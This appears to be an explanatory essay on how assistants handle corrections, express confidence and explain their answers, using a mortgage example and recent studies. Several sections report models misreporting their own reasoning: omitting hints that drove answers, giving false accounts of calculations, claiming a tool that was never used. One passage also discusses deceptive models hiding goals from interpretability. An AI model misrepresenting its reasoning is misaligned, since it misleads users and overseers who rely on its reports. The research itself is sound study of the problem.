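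Bayes' rule, used earlier to estimate what a person understands, shows how much more a conflicting document can lower confidence in an answer than a question like "Are you sure?" Suppose a figure the assistant gave has a 95% chance of being right. People might ask "Are you sure?" 20% of the time when a figure is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The question lowers the chance only to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.015), or 93%. A bank letter with a different figure might turn up 1% of the time if the assistant is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. That would lower the chance to 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.04), or 19%. These rates are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Both messages justify rechecking the figure, since that takes seconds, but only the letter gives the assistant much reason to expect a different result.

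### A procedure for corrections

The steps below apply whoever turns out to be right. They draw on the experiments above, but the sequence as a whole is untested.

1. Locate the disputed step. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash dealt successfully with planted errors in 82% of its replies without any feedback, in 85% when the user only said that something was wrong and in 91% when the user named the problem. If the person hasn't said which point they dispute, the assistant should ask.

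2. Recheck that step apart from the earlier answer. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a worked calculation containing one planted mistake. When the user challenged the result, the model corrected it in only 57% or 38% of replies, depending on the wording. The detailed working seems to have protected the error. It's safer to start again from the original inputs, preferably with a different method, a calculator or a separate request that leaves out the old answer.

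3. Say whether the answer has changed, and why. The assistant should do this after the check, since an apology beforehand concedes a point that may be correct. If the answer stands, it should say what is right in the objection and what evidence would change the result.

4. Withdraw every conclusion that depended on a wrong step. The assistant should name each one and put the new values in one place. Otherwise the old ones remain in the conversation, where both the person and the model may use them again.

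### When the person is right

Suppose the assistant had given the monthly payment on the 30-year loan as 1,174, and the person replies that the bank's letter lists 1,074. The assistant recalculates the disputed payment from the loan of 200,000, the rate of 5% and the 360 payments, and gets 1,074. As a second check, it calculates that payments of 1,174 would clear the debt in just under 25 years, so 1,174 can't be the payment on a 30-year loan.

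Three other figures depended on the mistake:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total interest on the 30-year loan | 222,600 | 186,500 |
| Interest saved by the 15-year loan | 137,900 | 101,800 |
| Extra monthly cost of the 15-year loan | 408 | 508 |

Both of the last two changes weaken the case for the 15-year loan, so the assistant can't just replace one number and leave its recommendation standing. It could write:

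"You're right, the payment is 1,074. I recalculated it from the loan, the rate and the term, and my earlier figure would have paid off the loan five years too soon. The 15-year loan therefore saves you less interest than I said, 101,800, and costs you more extra each month, 508. I'm withdrawing my recommendation until we know whether you can afford 1,582 a month."

This message explains what was wrong with the figure but not why the model produced it, which the assistant may be unable to tell.

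### When the model is right

In turn 5 of the original conversation, the person rejects 186,500 because the doubling rule gives 169,400. That rule is a reason, but it is also the disputed step, and it adds no new fact about the loan.

The assistant first recalculates the total from the inputs and gets 186,500 again. Then it tests the person's figure. If the interest were 169,400, the person would repay 369,400 in all, or about 1,026 a month for 360 months. But at 5% interest, payments of 1,026 would leave about 39,600 of the loan unpaid after 30 years. The assistant could write:

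"I checked the total again and it's still 186,500. You're right that more years mean more interest, but the interest doesn't grow in proportion to the years. If the interest were 169,400, you'd pay about 1,026 a month, and after 30 years you'd still owe about 39,600. If your bank's letter shows a different rate or fee, I can redo this if you send me the numbers."

No result depended on a wrong step, so the assistant has nothing to withdraw. If the person only repeats that the figure is wrong, the assistant should keep it and ask which part of the check they doubt. If they mention that their bank charges 4.5%, that is new evidence, and the assistant should recalculate everything that used the old rate.

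### When to summarise or start again

When someone catches a single slip early, correcting it in the same conversation is enough. If an error returns after a correction, or the requirements are scattered over many turns, starting a new conversation works better. Laban and colleagues advise people to ask the model to combine all their requests into one instruction, then open a new chat with it. Staying in the old chat helps less. Repeating all earlier details in every message improved results by 15–20%, but they were still worse than when one message contained everything. Warning the model that details would arrive over several turns improved results by only about 1%.

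A fresh chat doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks, as the 81 persistent errors in Tran's study show, so the person or the system needs to add a source that contains the answer. In Tran's tests with four models, a retrieved sentence containing the answer repaired 67–76% of persistent errors, while one without it repaired at most 16% and could make models abandon correct answers.

If a model is to correct an answer later, a summary has to keep the material the answer was based on. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models that had a summary without the source material couldn't repair a wrong result. When asked "are you sure?", they repeated it or declined to answer. They recalculated when asked the same question with the source restored. Huang and colleagues found that one-sentence summaries of a model's replies often worked better than the full replies, but their test kept the person's messages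 in full.

For the mortgage, a good opening message for a new chat would be: "I want to borrow 200,000 at a fixed 5%. My bank's letter says 1,074 a month over 30 years. Please compare that with a 15-year loan, per month and in total. I haven't worked out what I can afford, and I don't yet see why twice the years costs more than twice the interest." This includes the inputs, the source of the payment figure and what the person still doesn't understand, but leaves out the wrong payment and the old recommendation so the model can't build on them again.

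## Helping the person judge what the model knows

In turn 7 of the mortgage conversation, the person asks how sure the assistant is. They can't look inside the model, so they judge from what it writes and how it did on earlier questions. Researchers call the picture people form this way a mental model. People use it to decide which answers to accept and which to check.

### What people go by

Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so fluency is weak evidence of accuracy. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people still rely on it when they lack the time or knowledge to assess the content. Length and confident wording also make answers more convincing. Zheng and colleagues found that people check an answer less after the assistant has asked them clarifying questions.

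People also generalise from past success. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this across 79 kinds of task. In each example, a person estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. When the questions were paired at random, people mostly left their estimates unchanged. They may expect a model that can do college physics to do elementary maths, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

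This kind of reasoning works fairly well for people, who usually learn easier things first, but it can fail for models. In a hypothetical example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Someone who has seen the second model succeed may use it for all three. With equal numbers of each kind of question, it gets two thirds right, while the first model gets everything right because the person uses it only for arithmetic. The more capable model makes more errors because its successes mislead the person about what else it can do.

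Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, though larger models did better when the consequences were minor. The comparison used a program that predicts people's judgements, and the models are now old. But the mortgage customer could easily make the same error, since an assistant that calculates interest correctly may still have no information about their bank's fees.

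### Calibration and discrimination

A person's confidence in a model's answers can be too high or too low overall, or it can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares people's confidence with the model's own in both respects. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the two kinds of confidence match the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

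To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. To measure discrimination, they calculate how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives 50%, and perfect discrimination gives 100%.

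Suppose the mortgage assistant answers ten questions and gets six right. It states a confidence of 90% or 60% for each answer. The person is 95% confident in answers with long explanations and 85% confident in the others.

| Answer | Explanation | Model's stated confidence | Person's confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| 2 | Long | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | Short | 90% | 85% | Yes |
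| 4 | Short | 90% | 85% | Yes |
| 5 | Long | 90% | 95% | No |
| 6 | Long | 60% | 95% | Yes |
| 7 | Short | 60% | 85% | Yes |
| 8 | Long | 60% | 95% | No |
| 9 | Short | 60% | 85% | No |
| 10 | Short | 60% | 85% | No |

The average confidence is 90% for the person and 75% for the model, but only 60% of the answers are right. The model is right on 80% of the answers given 90% confidence and on 40% of those given 60%, so its calibration error is (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points. The person's confidence is 95% in one group of answers and 85% in the other, but 60% of the answers are right in both groups, so the person's calibration error is (35 + 25) / 2 = 30 points.

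Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. Counting ties as half, the model's confidence is higher for the right answer in 17 of them (71%), and the person's in 12 (50%). If the person has time to check only five answers and chooses the five that the model gave 60%, they find three of the four errors. If they choose the five they trust least, they find two, the same number they would expect to find by choosing at random.

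If an assistant is right 60% of the time and a person lowers their confidence in every answer to 60%, they will be perfectly calibrated but still won't know which answers to check. A general warning that the assistant makes mistakes can therefore improve calibration while leaving discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, unchanged.

### How large the gaps are

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people and showed each 40 questions with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls GPT-4o) answered short trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For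 trivia, it was the probability the model assigned to the word "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' normal explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that began with phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The researchers then picked out the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence.

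| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error, in points** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| People, normal explanations | 26 | 29 | 17 |
| People, matched wording | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| People, normal explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| People, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

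The discrimination gap was large for all three models, but the calibration gap was small for GPT-4o mini. The choice of questions may also have widened the calibration gap. The researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50–63% right. GPT-4o mini got 85% right on a broader set of trivia questions, so someone who expected the same accuracy here would have seemed overconfident.

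The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and the confidence phrase, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the answer and the phrase.

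The benefit of matched wording is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. No participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 20 points and discrimination was 65%. Both figures are still better than with normal explanations.

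Matched wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who has another way to find the right one, so an assistant that expresses doubt should also say where to check.

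Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than their internal probabilities warrant. The first is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that a model that has already given an answer may tend to continue with text that supports it. They tested neither idea, but later work on models' confidence in their own answers fits the second.

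### Asking the model for a number

A person can also ask the assistant to state its confidence as a percentage. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these percentages are in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

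To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these probabilities with official life tables. The models gave higher probabilities for wider margins, but the increase was smaller than it should have been. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% on average, while the actual probability was 10%. For 20 years, they stated 81%, while the actual probability was 92%.

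Models trained to reason before answering did much better, with a correlation of 0.94 between their stated confidence and the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. This is encouraging, but the margin in the question makes its difficulty obvious, while a long chain of logic has no similar sign that it contains an error.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models an exam question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer appeared either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's. The models were more confident when it appeared as their own, whichever way the researchers asked.

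| How the model expressed its confidence | Extra confidence in "its own" answer, in points |
|---|---|
| Internal probability of "true" | 16 |
| A percentage | 18 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 27 |

These are averages, and the models differed a lot. When they expressed confidence in words, the difference was 46 points for Qwen3 30B but only 2.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. The pattern fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that models give evidence less weight when it appears as the user's opinion. It doesn't contradict the evidence on sycophancy, because the user in this experiment didn't dispute anything the model had said.

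Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend showing the model its answer as though the user had written it, then asking for its confidence. This reduced the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. But the researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost any drop in confidence would have reduced the error. The gain may be smaller for answers a model would choose itself. A person can easily try this technique by pasting an answer into a new chat and asking how likely it is to be right.

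### What "probably" conveys

Most assistants express doubt in words, if at all. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked models to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm certain" in each answer. When GPT-4o used a strongly confident phrase in English, it was wrong 11% of the time, compared with 38% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

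The researchers then showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. In English, they relied on strongly confident openings 66% of the time, and even more often on plain ones such as "The answer is...". People therefore take a plain statement as a sign of certainty, so leaving out any mention of confidence still affects whether they rely on a reply.

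Multiplying the two English figures for GPT-4o (0.66 × 0.11) gives about a 7% chance that a person relies on a confident wrong answer. In Japanese, the chance is 12%. These estimates assume that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is reasonable here because participants couldn't see the answers. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but participants also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese. The same hedge may therefore express less doubt in one language than in another.

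Readers of the same language also disagree about how much doubt a phrase expresses. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a phrase by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Its system estimates how confident a reply sounds and corrects that estimate using the model's past accuracy. It then looks up phrases with a similar range and has a language model rewrite the reply. The system reduced calibration error by up to 58%, but language models rather than people judged how confident the phrases in its list sounded. Giving the reason for the doubt is simpler, since "I haven't seen your contract" leaves less room for interpretation than "probably".

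### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot wrong answers. They gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| Answer came with | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Difference, in points |
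|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | +3 |

Without explanations or sources, people followed the model's wrong answers more often than its right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources alone made them follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often.

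The best choice depends on how often the assistant is right. When half of the assistant's answers were wrong, people answered 53% of questions correctly with sources alone and 52% with both. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, they would answer 0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8 = 69% correctly with sources alone and 74% with both. Sources alone would give higher accuracy only if the assistant were right less than about 57% of the time.

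People opened a source in only 26% of the cases that had sources, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the model's answer was wrong, those who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. This may be because more careful people opened more sources. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad or invented ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

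Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. People still followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so part of the difference may come from the questions. An assistant that finds a contradiction in its reply should correct it or point it out rather than count on the person to notice.

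A later experiment suggests that the problem isn't limited to trivia. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and facts about the person, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but no style made their decisions more accurate. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, much of the extra reliance seemed to be on wrong predictions. The effect appeared even though participants learned the right answer after every decision.

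### Attaching doubt to one claim

These experiments used replies with a single answer, but an assistant's reply often contains several claims, some more certain than others. Suppose the mortgage assistant is 99% sure of the total interest, 70% sure that the bank allows extra repayments without a fee and 50% sure that the person can afford the 15-year loan. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%. Stating that figure would make the person doubt a sound calculation, while stating the average, 73%, would hide how uncertain the weakest claim is.

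It is more useful to say what each claim depends on and how to check it:

| Claim | What it depends on | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The 30-year loan costs 186,500 in interest | The loan, rate and term | Enter them in a loan calculator |
| Extra repayments are free | The bank's terms | Read the section on early repayment |
| The 15-year loan is affordable | Income, savings and other costs | Subtract 1,582 from what is left each month |

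The assistant could write: "I calculated the interest, and the figure is right as long as the rate stays at 5%. I'm assuming that your bank lets you repay early without a fee, but I haven't seen its terms, so you may want to check them before you sign. I can't tell whether you can afford 1,582 a month until I know your budget." Each doubt appears next to the claim it concerns, along with a way to resolve it. A closing line such as "I may be wrong about some of this" would apply equally to all three claims, so the person wouldn't know which one to check first.

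None of these studies tested this exact format. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments that highlighted the uncertain parts of a reply or added phrases of doubt, and only some of these versions helped. The assistant should reserve notes about uncertainty for claims that could change the person's decision, because hedging every sentence makes the important doubts harder to find.

### Agentic interpretability

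So far, the assistant has only labelled its answers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, a different team from the one that tested sources, propose that a model should teach people about itself. The approach has three components:

- Proactive assistance: the model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for a question.
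- Multi-turn interaction: the person's understanding develops over a conversation, with room for follow-up questions and corrections.
- A mutual mental model: the model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help them form a better picture of the model.

For example, if the mortgage customer seems to trust every figure equally, the assistant could point out that it calculated the interest but only assumed there was no fee. Kim and colleagues argue that without an understanding of the person, a model has to guess what they need or explain everything at length. They contrast their approach with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internals directly, such as the probes described earlier.

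In their most ambitious example, Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation and teach a chess player something no human yet knows. AlphaZero plays better than any person, and researchers had already taught grandmasters some new concepts from it. After finding that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, the imagined version introduces a new idea, labelled "super_chess_37", through puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and answers the player's questions. The player could show what they had learned by recognising the idea in new positions. Such conversations are difficult to test, however, because the person's replies shape the explanation.

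One objection is that all this depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could leave out whatever it was hiding, and understanding the person well would help it do so convincingly. Kim and colleagues accept much of this and recommend inspective methods where the stakes are high, such as when checking a model for hidden goals. But they argue that most advanced models in 2025 did not consistently show severe, open deception, so people should use this period to learn as much as they can from these models.

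They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, much as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see. They argue that even without access to the internals, long questioning gives a deceptive model many chances to contradict itself.

This reply does more to limit the proposal than to answer the objection. In the version with altered internals, the independent evidence comes from the inspective methods, and the paper reports no experiment on whether long questioning exposes deception. A cooperative model can also mislead people about itself by mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often don't know why they do well on some tasks and badly on others. A model that doesn't know its own weaknesses can't warn anyone about them, however well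 it understands the person it is talking to.

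## Answering "Why did you say that?"

In turn 7 of the mortgage conversation, the person asks why the assistant recommended the 15-year loan, and the assistant replies that the loan saves about 101,800 in interest. The loan does save that much, but this doesn't show that the saving led to the recommendation, or what the assistant would have said if the person's situation had been different.

### Three meanings of the question

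A person who asks "Why did you recommend that?" may want the reasons that support the recommendation, the causes that produced it, or the changes that would have led to a different one. Lower total interest is a reason, and the person's use of the word "cheaper" might be a cause. The recommendation might have been different if the person's income had been too low for payments of 1,582 a month.

Something can cause a model's answer without being a reason for it. For example, a model may favour whichever option the person named first. If changing a detail reverses the answer, that detail was one of the causes, but the reversal doesn't show how the model used it.

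Someone choosing a loan mostly needs the reasons for the answer and the changes that would alter it, because they can check both against the bank's figures and their own budget. Someone who suspects the assistant of favouring a particular bank needs to know what caused the answer. When the question doesn't make clear which explanation the person needs, the assistant can give the main reason and the most likely change in two sentences.

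### What the assistant can base its reply on

| Material | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | What the person said and what the assistant openly assumed | Which of these statements affected the answer |
| Tool records | Which calculation or search ran, with what inputs and result | Whether the result decided the answer |
| Reasoning text written before the answer | Considerations the model wrote down in advance | Causes it didn't write down |
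| An account composed afterwards | Reasons that fit the answer | Whether they had any influence on it |

Tool records are logs that software keeps when a model uses a calculator, a search engine or another program. If the log shows that a loan calculator received 200,000, 5% and 360 months and returned 1,074, the person knows where that figure came from. Without a log, a model can describe a calculation that never happened. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have to work out the cosine of 23,423. When researchers traced part of its internal processing, they found signs of a guess but none of a calculation.

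Many newer models write a long reasoning text before they answer. This text can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But some companies hide it, and some chat systems delete it before the next turn, so neither the person nor the model can consult it when the person asks why.

### Causes missing from the reasoning text

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning text leaves out a cause of its answer by planting one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert prefers option B. If the answer changes to B, the hint was probably the cause, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the history of this method. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that such hints changed models' answers while the written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025,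 Chen, Benton and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged 54% of the hints that encouraged them to agree with someone and 36% of those that encouraged them to be consistent.

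A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise a hint's influence and systematically suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. The search may also have counted texts that mention a hint without stating that the model relied on it. Either way, a person who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

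The exact percentages depend on the judging method. In related work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also covers only one known cause at a time, so a model that acknowledges the hint may still leave out something else that influenced its answer. If the mortgage customer had mentioned a friend who strongly recommends 15-year loans, the assistant's reasoning might discuss only interest even if the friend's opinion had changed its recommendation.

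### Explanations composed afterwards

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote the cause of a model's answer into its reasoning text. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they started the model's reasoning with an inserted sentence instructing it to leave Einstein out, for either a plausible reason (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

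| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lists that included the expected item** | | | |
| Nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| **Replies that disclosed the inserted reason** | | | |
| Plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

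The inserted sentence changed most of the lists, so reasoning text can cause an answer. But when asked, the models mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. They may have rarely mentioned the extreme reason partly because they were trained against hateful statements, so the plausible reason is the better guide to ordinary conversations. But two of the three models usually left out the plausible reason too. At least one reply described the inserted sentence accurately, so the model still had access to it in that case.

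A model can also give a false account of a simple calculation that nobody has interfered with. In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It used two parallel paths: one estimated the sum at around 92, and the other worked out the exact last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

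The school method is a good reason to accept 95, because anyone can follow it and check the result. As far as the trace shows, the model didn't use this method, but tracing captures only part of what happens in the network. The researchers suggest that a model learns to calculate and learns to explain calculations through separate processes. Its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the 1, but no descriptions of its own internal paths.

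### Whether an explanation predicts other answers

Planted hints work as a test only when models follow them, and newer models increasingly don't. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. An explanation that reveals how a model decides should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, a property researchers call simulatability.

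The study turned seven datasets into yes-or-no style questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, and whom a self-driving car should spare. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Another model, the predictor, then predicted the first model's answer to a similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. In six of the datasets, the similar question came from the same data and differed from the first in one or two details. The study covered 7,000 pairs of questions, 18 models and five predictors.

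Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is 9 percentage points, but the most it could have gained was 30. Mayne and colleagues divide one by the other to get the normalized simulatability gain:

Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain here is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, so the explanations corrected the equivalent of three in ten wrong predictions. A gain of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and 0% would mean the explanations didn't help. A negative gain would mean they made predictions worse.

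| Model giving the explanation | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The first two rows are the lowest and highest of the 18. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models didn't consistently explain themselves better. More reasoning before the answer helped little. The subject made a bigger difference. The average gain was 43% for diabetes and 6% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where some small models' explanations made predictions significantly worse.

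For the Qwen models, explanations written for the reader helped predictors more than the reasoning text did, though the reasoning text was about five times as long. Young's results suggest that the reasoning text mentions more of the causes, but a reader may still learn less from it because the important causes are harder to find.

To test whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, whichever model wrote it, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation cited how recently she had joined, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cited her low pay for her age and education. A second question gave her a longer time at the company and a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now answered that she would stay, while Claude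 Sonnet 4.5 still answered that she would leave. All five predictors got both of these answers right when given the model's own explanation, and wrong when given the other model's.

Most cases were less clear-cut. Averaged by model family, the normalized gain was 30–36% with a model's own explanations and 28–33% with another model's. A model's own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But another model's explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The models also wrote some of their explanations before answering, so those explanations could have influenced the answers.

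### When the explanation points the wrong way

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6–15% of cases, and in about 7% for the leading models. The definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict.

One dilemma involved a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. It could carry on into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to carry on, and both explained that a car should avoid actively swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that carrying on would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, both models chose to swerve, which they would not have done if the principle they gave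 had determined their choices.

Gender may have influenced the choice without being mentioned in the explanations, but each model answered each version only once, and a model may choose more or less at random between outcomes it considers equal. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 described its choice as arbitrary. Telling bias from chance would require repeated answers to both versions.

On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation had changed between the two questions, but not when sensitive characteristics (race, sex or age) had. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the details that mattered most for the task.

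### What people gain from explanations

The predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models. The volunteers saw a general-knowledge question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. The volunteers saw no explanation in the first phase and GPT-4's explanation of its original answer in the second.

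| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The normalized gain by Mayne and colleagues' formula is 0.020 / 0.386, or about 5%. With 700 predictions per phase, two percentage points is 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. If we treat the predictions as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points worse to 7 points better. The confidence ratings rose far more. Practice may have contributed to both increases, because the explanations always came second.

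The volunteers' comments show when explanations helped and when they didn't. For a question about school lunches in the United States, GPT-4's explanation mentioned a programme for eligible pupils, and a volunteer could apply the eligibility condition directly to the new question. Other explanations didn't cover the detail that had changed. Explanations could also distract people. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one volunteer thought GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

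### Why the two studies differ

Different observers are the obvious explanation, but Hong and Roth's results support it less than they seem to. Two language models given the same kind of task became more accurate with explanations, by about 30 and 15 percentage points. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one typical comparison, the weaker model attempted 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. The explanations mostly made it more willing to answer, much as they made the volunteers more confident.

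This can't explain the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, since their predictors gave an answer every time. Without an explanation, those predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%. The two strongest predictors made this mistake least and gained only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11–12 for the others. People who already predict well may also gain less from explanations.

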